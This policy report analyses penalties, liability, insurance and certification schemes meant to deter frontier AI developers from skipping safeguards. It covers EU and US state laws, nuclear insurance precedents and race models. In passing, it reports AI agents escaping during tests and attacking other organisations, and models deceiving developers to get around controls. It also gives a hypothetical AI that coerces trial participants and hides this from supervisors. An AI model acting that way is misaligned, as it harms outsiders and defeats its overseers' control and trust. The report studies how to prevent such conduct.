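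California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, with fines that apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*.

| Law | Maximum fine | What it punishes | When it applies |
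|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Failing to document a model, summarise its training data or have a copyright policy. For the most advanced models, also failing to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents or keep them secure | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | Failing to publish or submit a required document, making false statements about risk, failing to report a critical incident, or breaking the company's own safety framework | Since January 2026 |
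| New York RAISE Act | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | The same failures as in California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | The same failures as in California, and failing to have an independent audit | Audits from 2028 |

Of these laws, only the AI Act directly requires a developer to reduce the danger its models pose. The state laws punish a developer for failing to do what it said it would. California and New York require a safety framework to cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. But neither state defines an unacceptable level of risk, so a developer that promises little can release a dangerous model without violating its framework.

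The state fines are also far smaller than the gains from racing. If one breach in five led to a fine, California would need to fine a company for 2,500 separate violations to deter it from pursuing the $500 million gain. If all three states imposed their maximum fines for the same breach, and New York and Illinois treated it as a repeat offence, the company would pay $7 million.

A $1 million fine may still be enough to make companies publish documents. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website, so detection is almost certain, and the company saves little by not writing one. The fine is much less useful against a company that secretly skips an expensive safeguard. Bad publicity may deter that company more than the fine does, but only if someone discovers the breach.

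California lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025), which called the stakes "modest", reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had pushed the penalties down. Even a $30 million fine would not have deterred the breach in the example.

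California's lawmakers also narrowed what companies must report. Under the final law, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty to report it unless it met the test for deception. A developer can therefore comply with the law without telling the state about a serious warning sign.

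### What the EU has done so far

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for a misleading answer, and the office can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

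In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies. Lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. On November 6, the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that requests for information always come first and investigations were also possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This suggests that the investigation reported in October consisted of questions rather than formal proceedings.

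Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If she is right, companies will fail to report some of the most worrying incidents, even when the law requires it, because they haven't noticed them.

The EU's record with large online platforms suggests that fines for AI companies may be rare. The Commission has enforced the Digital Services Act against platforms since April 2023. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that the Commission has reached a preliminary finding of a breach in 20 cases and fined three companies between €120 million and €550 million each. If the AI Office detected half of all breaches and fined companies in three of every 20 cases it detected, the chance of a fine would be 7.5%. Deterring a breach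 that gained a company $500 million would then take a fine of about $6.7 billion.

That calculation is harsh on the Commission, because some cases are still open and others ended when the company agreed to change. The Commission says it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. But a company that expects a chance to correct its behaviour before it is fined has less reason to follow the rule from the start.

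Fining American companies also risks political retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. By early November, three months in, the Commission's only known steps against developers were requests for information.

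### Penalties other than fines

The Commission says it can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This could cost a developer much more than a fine. If a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion earned a quarter of that in the EU, it would lose $2.5 billion in sales from a three-month ban there. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to fix problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. He says in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-time fine.

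A ban also hurts the customers who rely on the model, so a regulator may hesitate to impose one. It doesn't stop the developer from training and using the model elsewhere, which matters because the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing. Withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded achieves even less.

A licence would require developers to show that a project is safe before they start it. The regulator could stop an unlicensed project without having to discover every skipped safeguard, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. But officials would have to judge safety in advance with today's poor tests, so they could delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

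New York and Illinois have created a requirement similar to a licence but much weaker. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the agency's costs. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but doesn't have to show that the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

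Governments could also tax the risk. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed charging companies for the harm their activities do to others, which is now called a Pigouvian tax. A developer that had to pay for the expected harm would go ahead with a project only if it was still worthwhile after the tax. The government wouldn't need to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

The right tax is very hard to set. If a training run adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the tax should be $10 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it should be $1 billion. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to choose between those amounts, and a mistake could do serious harm by allowing too much danger if the tax is too low or stopping useful work if it is too high.

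A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, and California and New York already use computing power to define a frontier model. If the tax applied to every developer, it would also slow them all without changing their order in the race. But a flat tax would charge a safety test at the same rate as an experiment that makes a model more dangerous. A discount for safety research would help, but like a tax credit, it would give companies an incentive to relabel other work as safety research.

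The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a government doesn't know companies' costs, a limit works better than a tax if the harm from each extra unit of activity rises steeply and the cost of each further cut does not. This favours a limit on AI development if the danger grows quickly beyond some level, although nobody knows where that level is.

Personal penalties would reach the executives who make the decisions. Shareholders pay a company's fine, and an executive whose company wins the AI race may still become much richer. Since 2002, American law has required chief executives of listed companies to certify their companies' financial statements, and willfully certifying false ones can mean up to 20 years in prison. By contrast, the main fines in the three state AI laws fall only on the company.

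A law could similarly require an AI executive to certify that the company had run its safety tests and reported the results honestly. Punishing executives for every accident would be less sensible, because even careful developers can have accidents and because it could encourage executives to avoid learning about risks. Executives who had to certify specific tests would find it harder to claim they didn't know about a risk.

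### Making breaches easier to detect

In the example, raising the detection rate from one breach in five to one in two cuts the required fine by 60%. Employees can help detect breaches, because they may know about a skipped safeguard that no outsider could see.

California's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, even if the company has broken no law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company.

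Other employees have only California's general protection, which covers reports of legal violations but not of lawful dangers. This gap is significant because the state laws allow many dangerous things. An engineer who sees a problem in a training run may not have a safety job, and lawmakers dropped contractors from the bill before passing it. The special protection might help the three researchers OpenAI fired in October, depending on their duties and whom they had told. Illinois has similar protections, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

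The EU lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report anonymously to the AI Office through a secure inbox, where they can also answer follow-up questions (Help Net Security). Anonymity helps if the information could have come from many people, but members of a small safety team may easily guess who sent a report.

A reward could persuade more people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same percentages of California's maximum fine would come to at most $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career at a leading AI company. For the EU maximum in the example, 10% would be $120 million.

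Regulators can also test models themselves, and the Commission is building secure environments to do this for advanced models, according to etailment. Illinois will rely on yearly independent audits. Each company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and the auditor must list its staff's conflicts of interest and describe its methods. Outsiders can therefore judge the auditor as well as the company, which the White House accord doesn't guarantee.

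### Would penalties do more harm than good?

Some critics say binding rules will quickly go out of date. California and New York, for example, define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but better methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less. California's legislature noted that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks. The state's law asks an agency to recommend new definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to adopt them. New York's new AI office can add some reporting requirements by itself, which is faster.

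Requiring a company to follow its own framework avoids some of this problem because the company can update the framework as the technology changes. But it also lets the company set its own standard. A regulator with the power to update detailed rules could do better if it had enough experts.

The state laws largely protect small companies from the fixed costs of compliance by placing the heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But that threshold also exempts a well-funded laboratory with no sales yet from those duties, even if its model is as dangerous as a market leader's. The EU formula, by contrast, exposes small companies to larger maximum fines relative to their turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum of €15 million is 30% of turnover, although the Commission can impose less.

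A company can't escape these laws by moving its offices. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three state laws apply to any major developer whose models people in those states can use. A developer would have to give up its customers there to avoid the laws, so the risk that developers will leave is a weak objection to fines of a few million dollars. The objection would be stronger against heavy penalties in a small market that a company could leave without losing much revenue.

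The argument about China is more serious. If American developers had to delay their models and Chinese developers didn't, the United States could lose its lead. The EU's rules apply to both when they sell in Europe, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's August requests also went to Chinese companies. But American and European regulators can do little about a model that a Chinese company trains and uses in China.

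How much a rule would help China catch up depends on what it makes companies do. Publishing a report or hiring an auditor hardly delays a model. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up, so a safeguard that adds two weeks would use up little of that lead. The same delay for every new model would use up more, especially if new generations are only weeks apart. Fines as small as those in the state laws can't plausibly make companies lose the race to China, but they can't slow the race much either. The objection is a serious one against penalties large enough to work, and the answer depends on how dangerous the models are and whether China would accept similar limits.

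### Washington and the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to limit states' power to regulate AI. GovTech reported that states that didn't comply could lose federal broadband money. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, and Illinois passed its law the following July. The order didn't stop either state, though it may have discouraged others.

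A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law. This is called pre-emption, and courts decide how far it extends. Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule, because a developer that discovers a critical incident has 15 days to report it in California but 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and must deal with a different agency in each state.

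The states would each let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required comparable independent audits.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, losing the fines would matter little, but losing the incident reports and audits would matter more because others can use the information in them. For example, a published audit could help the Federal Trade Commission show that a company had deceived its customers, or help victims who sue for damages.

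Members of both parties have proposed binding federal rules. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, the proposals include independent audits, incident reports, tests before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November 2026.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of the bills on September 24. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. One violation lasting a year could cost $91 million, far more than under any of the state laws. But if the board caught one breach in five, the fine would deter only a violation that earned the company less than $50,000 a day. A $500 million gain spread over a year is about $1.4 million a day, well above that threshold. Some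 of the other proposals include the power to suspend a system, which could cost a developer much more than the fine.

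## Can liability and insurance make developers pay for the risks they take?

Tort law, which covers wrongful injuries, lets victims sue a company that harmed them even if it complied with every AI law. A fine, by contrast, goes to the government, and a company owes one only if officials find that it broke a rule. Damages in a lawsuit depend on how much harm the company did, so legislators don't have to guess in advance how dangerous AI is. Some legal scholars therefore want to govern AI mainly through lawsuits. This can succeed only if victims can prove their cases and the company can afford to pay.

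### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes a developer pay for harm its system causes only if the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability makes it pay however careful it was.

Suppose a model is expected to cause $100 million of harm a year. A well-known safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of that harm. An untried safety method would cost another $20 million and prevent a further $30 million of harm.

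| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Known safeguard | The developer adopts it | The developer adopts it |
| New method | The developer skips it | The developer adopts it |
| Harm that remains | $60m | $30m |
| Who bears that harm | The victims | The developer |
| Developer's total cost | $10m | $60m |

Under negligence, a court would expect the developer to use the known safeguard, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. But the court is unlikely to call a developer careless for not using an untried method. A developer that has the safeguard therefore owes nothing, and would gain nothing by spending $20 million on the new method. Under strict liability, spending that $20 million would save it $30 million in damages. This difference matters for AI because the known safety methods are still poor. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*,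 makes this one of his main arguments for strict liability.

The rules also differ in which models they keep off the market. A developer that would earn $40 million from a model would release it under negligence but not under strict liability. Keeping the model off the market is a good result if it is worth only $40 million to society, but many products are worth more to the public than their makers earn from them. Weil would subsidise those wider benefits directly instead of excusing developers from paying for harm.

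Negligence is also hard to prove. A victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and as Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a court won't accept "don't build the model" as an answer. Courts could instead treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already carries strict liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. California has taken a smaller step. According to LexBlog, the state's AB 316 prevents a company from escaping liability for harm involving AI by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

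### When the harm is larger than the company

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose only $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it may cause.

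The company would turn down a $3 billion safeguard that halved the chance of a disaster, because the safeguard would save it only $500 million on average, even though it would save society $5 billion. A precaution that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save society $8 billion on average but save the company nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it. A developer worth $50 billion would have even less incentive to prevent a disaster, since its expected loss is only $50 million.

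### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victims' actual losses.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. A court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, so the developer would pay for the whole $2 billion risk.

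Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for each victim's punitive damages. With his symbols slightly simplified, it is

S = N × (c/C) × (e/E)

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, here $2 billion; c is the victim's own loss, and C is the total compensable harm the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. In the example, c/C is one hundredth, and multiplying it by N gives $20 million.

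The last term measures how closely the victim's type of injury is linked to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, e is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, e is 0.2. E is the average across all compensable injuries. A victim with an e of 0.2, when the average is 1, would receive $4 million in punitive damages instead of $20 million. The term is meant to stop developers from reducing what they owe by preventing small failures that have little to do with large ones.

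The formula can set punitive damages too low when small failures are unlikely. Suppose the failure in the drug trial had a one-in-ten chance. A developer deciding whether to release the system would then expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a $2 billion risk. To make it expect the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion. The formula gives that result if C is the harm expected beforehand ($1 million), but Weil suggests estimating C from the harm the system actually did. If the failure had a 1-in-1,000 chance, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which a company worth $1 trillion couldn't pay.

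Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few near misses. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that near misses happen. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which could have sued over the cost of the attack. Under Weil's rule, a jury could also have considered what the same behaviour might have done to a power grid. But some organisations never noticed that AI models had attacked them, and heavier damages would give developers another reason to keep such incidents quiet.

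### What courts would have to do

Current law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional, but the ratio in the drug trial is 200 to 1. In 2007, it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it couldn't override the Court's reading of the Constitution.

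A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it is to do so. He also argues that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how the system failed. But a regulator can apply one estimate to the whole industry, while different juries could reach very different figures for similar models.

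Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, raises a broader objection about causation. AI could contribute to almost anything people do, so a developer liable for all customer misuse of its model could end up paying for much of the harm in society. American law doesn't let fraud victims sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money, which will often be the model's developer. Ball adds that a developer can always protect a closed model better than one that anyone can download, so a negligence standard could in practice become strict liability for downloadable models.

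Ball's comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks. A phone company isn't expected to listen to calls, but Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests as a task for which only a developer can take primary responsibility. A developer that can detect and refuse a request for help with a weapon has more control over misuse than a phone company does.

Lawsuits cannot make developers pay for every harm they help cause. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which leads OpenAI to hurry to stay ahead and release something dangerous. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it responsible. Liability therefore does little to reduce the pressure that developers put on one another, which is the main cause of danger in several models of the AI race.

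### What an insurer can make a developer do

A law could require developers to buy liability insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. Weil wants the required amount to rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. If an insurer sold $20 billion of cover and estimated a 1% chance each year of paying it all, it would charge at least $200 million a year. A developer that convinced the insurer that new safeguards had halved that chance would save $100 million a year. The insurer could also inspect the company, refuse cover without certain safeguards, and make the company pay the first part of any loss.

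Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this moral hazard. Some insurers have paid for safety research and enforced safety codes, while others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to hide information. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

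Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent them. He also argues that the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risks, and a premium makes them pay now for those risks. He proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Competing insurers might win business by asking fewer questions, and each would hesitate to fund safety research that its rivals could use. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, but it would have to keep each developer's commercial secrets from the others.

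Compulsory insurance is a common remedy for judgment-proof companies, and it works well for small ones. With $20 billion of cover, a developer worth $1 billion could pay for about 20 times as much harm. For a company worth $1 trillion, the same policy would add only 2% to what it could pay. The insurer's expected loss from the $10 trillion disaster would be only $20 million, so the premium would reflect a tiny part of the $10 billion in expected harm.

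Developers may not be able to buy much more cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could bear a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. It describes larger catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, as "all but uninsurable". It also predicts that insurers will struggle to price criminal misuse, as they have with hacking.

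Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear insurers faced the same difficulty. They worked out how an accident could develop and sent specialised engineers to inspect the plants. But engineers could study how a reactor's parts fail, whereas nobody can yet list the ways an advanced AI model might fail. An insurer can charge extra for its uncertainty, but the higher premium may still not match the actual risk.

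### Insurers back away

Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered harm from AI because they didn't mention it. Insurers are now removing this "silent" cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, so the policy still covers physical harm, according to *The coverage gap*. The insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

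Insurers worry most about many claims at once. An insurance broker at Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. Suppose instead that 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to a faulty AI system this year. If the failures are unrelated, the total loss will almost certainly be between $70 million and $130 million. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. The average loss is $100 million in both cases, but the second risk could ruin an insurer that had set aside $130 million.

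Insurers haven't stopped covering AI losses entirely. In April, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) advised that many ordinary policies still covered them, and Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) described a split market with no clear standard. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026). Insurers also sell separate AI policies. In 2025, for example, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from malfunctioning chatbots through Armilla, a start-up that assesses a model before offering cover.

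Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI. The exclusions could still put pressure on developers, because a hospital that can't insure its chatbot may insist on a safer one or ask the developer to cover any damages. The cover available to developers themselves looks small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One Minnesota solar company is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results invented a lawsuit against the company.

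### The nuclear bargain of 1957

The American nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance for almost 70 years. In the 1950s, companies didn't want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total, $560 million. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) reports that this cap lasted until 1982. Congress has since replaced the government's share with a charge on reactor owners.

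| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, through a policy for each site | $500m |
| Second | Every reactor owner, after an accident anywhere in the country | Up to about $158m per reactor, or about $15bn in all |
| Above the cap | Nobody has to pay, but Congress has promised to consider further compensation | Not fixed |

Victims of a nuclear accident can claim only through the plant operator's cover, even if a supplier caused the accident. If the accident is serious enough, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences, so victims needn't prove that it was careless. The regulator decides which accidents qualify, and it decided that Three Mile Island did not. A similar law for AI could lead to disputes over which accidents qualify, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disagreement over what counts as an "AI incident".

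After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly paid the living expenses of families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the limit. The Act therefore worked for the worst accident it has faced, but it has not been tested by a much larger one. The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, including dismantling the plant, at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion).

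Critics call the cap a subsidy because the public bears any loss above it and the industry pays nothing for this protection. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Two other economists corrected the second figure to about $2 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at about $600,000. The estimates vary so much because nobody knows how likely a huge accident is. Supporters of the cap reply that a utility couldn't pay for such an accident anyway, and that taxpayers haven't yet had to pay for one.

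Trout proposes a bargain for AI similar to the one the Price-Anderson Act made for nuclear power, with strict liability, compulsory insurance and a cap on liability. He thinks a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful, and that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. Weil opposes copying the Act. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear as much of the extreme risk as possible.

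A cap near the nuclear level would remove most of the incentive that liability gives the richest developers. The company in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion, and its expected loss from the $10 trillion disaster is $1 billion without a cap, $200 million with a cap of $200 billion, and about $16 million with the nuclear cap. Trout's original justification was that a cap does little harm if it is higher than anything the company could pay, but this company could pay more than either cap.

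The second layer of nuclear insurance, which all reactor owners pay into after an accident at any of them, might be a more useful model for AI. If five AI developers each promised to pay up to $20 billion after an accident at any of them, victims could claim up to $100 billion, and each developer would want the others to be careful. But a reactor owner that causes an accident pays no more into this layer than the others do. Reactor owners are careful partly because an accident could destroy their own reactor. An AI developer might be able to keep its model running after an accident, so it should owe a larger share for accidents it causes.

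### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

Some proposals would instead reward careful developers with protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in which the government licenses several private regulators. Every company in the industry would have to choose one but could switch later. The government would decide what results it wanted, and the regulators would compete to achieve them at the lowest cost.

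Ball adapted this idea into a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers every year. Victims couldn't sue a certified developer over harm caused by a customer's misuse of its model, but the developer would lose this safe harbour if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball argues that private certifiers can adapt faster than a government agency, and that it is risky to let a single badly judged lawsuit set the rules for an industry that competes with China.

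The safe harbour wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. A company whose agents escaped during a test and attacked someone would still have to pay, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had no protection for the break-ins of 2026. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as ending protection once property damage reaches $500 million. Above that level, or for all claims, a court could instead presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

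Developers would join if certification cost them less than the lawsuits it prevented. If certification cost $30 million a year, a developer expecting to pay $100 million in damages would join, while one expecting to pay $10 million would stay out. The scheme could therefore attract the developers with the most dangerous products. That would be welcome if certifiers made those products safer, but otherwise it would only leave victims with less compensation.

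### What California enacted

California's SB 813 began as a version of this plan. Fathom, an AI policy group where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). An early version would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Lawmakers later removed that presumption.

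Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The law requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can therefore mention its audit in court, but it can still be sued and lose.

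Newsom signed a second bill, AB 1405, on the same day. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may offer or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and the state can remove auditors that break the rules from the register. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no protection from lawsuits for audited companies.

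### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Developers that can choose their certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one, which gives certifiers that need customers a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Ball's main remedy is to let the government revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores serious failings at even one developer. All of the certifier's customers would then lose their legal protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers with a reputation for leniency.

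The government might hesitate to use such a harsh penalty. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction over the Enron scandal, leaving American companies with four large auditors. Three years later, the Justice Department settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of prosecuting it, and many observers thought the department feared losing another large auditor. Frontier AI might have only two or three certifiers, so revoking one certifier's licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

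Leniency is also hard to detect when the danger is a rare disaster. If a certifier were so lax that its customers together ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, it would still have a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years. Hadfield and Clark's plan to judge private regulators by results would work much better for common harms, such as fraud. For catastrophes, the government itself would have to inspect the certifiers' work, which would require some of the expertise that private certification was supposed to provide.

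California's new laws deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. A verification organisation may charge market rates, but its fee can't depend on what it finds, and the state can suspend it for failing to follow proper standards. Developers still choose and pay their auditors. Because an audit gives a developer no immunity, developers have less to gain from a lenient audit than they would under Ball's plan. They also have less to gain from a strict one, so they may see little reason to pay for an audit at all.

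## When do rewards work better than penalties?

A reward and a penalty of the same size can give a developer the same reason to be careful, as in the earlier example of a safety measure that costs 10. But a penalty can also deter a developer from taking a worthwhile risk or joining a voluntary scheme, and a reward can go to a company that only looks careful. Researchers have used several formal models to study when these side effects matter.

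### Safe and unsafe developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race between two developers. A safe developer pays 1 per round for precautions and moves forward one step. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to complete 100 steps wins 10,000, and the two split the prize if they tie. They also share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings.

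The model has 100 developers, which race in pairs and imitate each other rather than work out their best strategy. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy. If the other earns d more, the chance of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice.

Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if

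p > 1 − 1/s

Safe development spreads by imitation only if the risk is higher still:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 is there because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of disaster | Better for developers as a group | What spreads without incentives | Effect of penalties | Effect of rewards |
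|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Can suppress unsafe work if they are strong and cheap | Almost none |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Reduce unsafe work | Reduce unsafe work, but usually no more than penalties do |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None needed | None needed |

The incentives come from rival developers rather than a government. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

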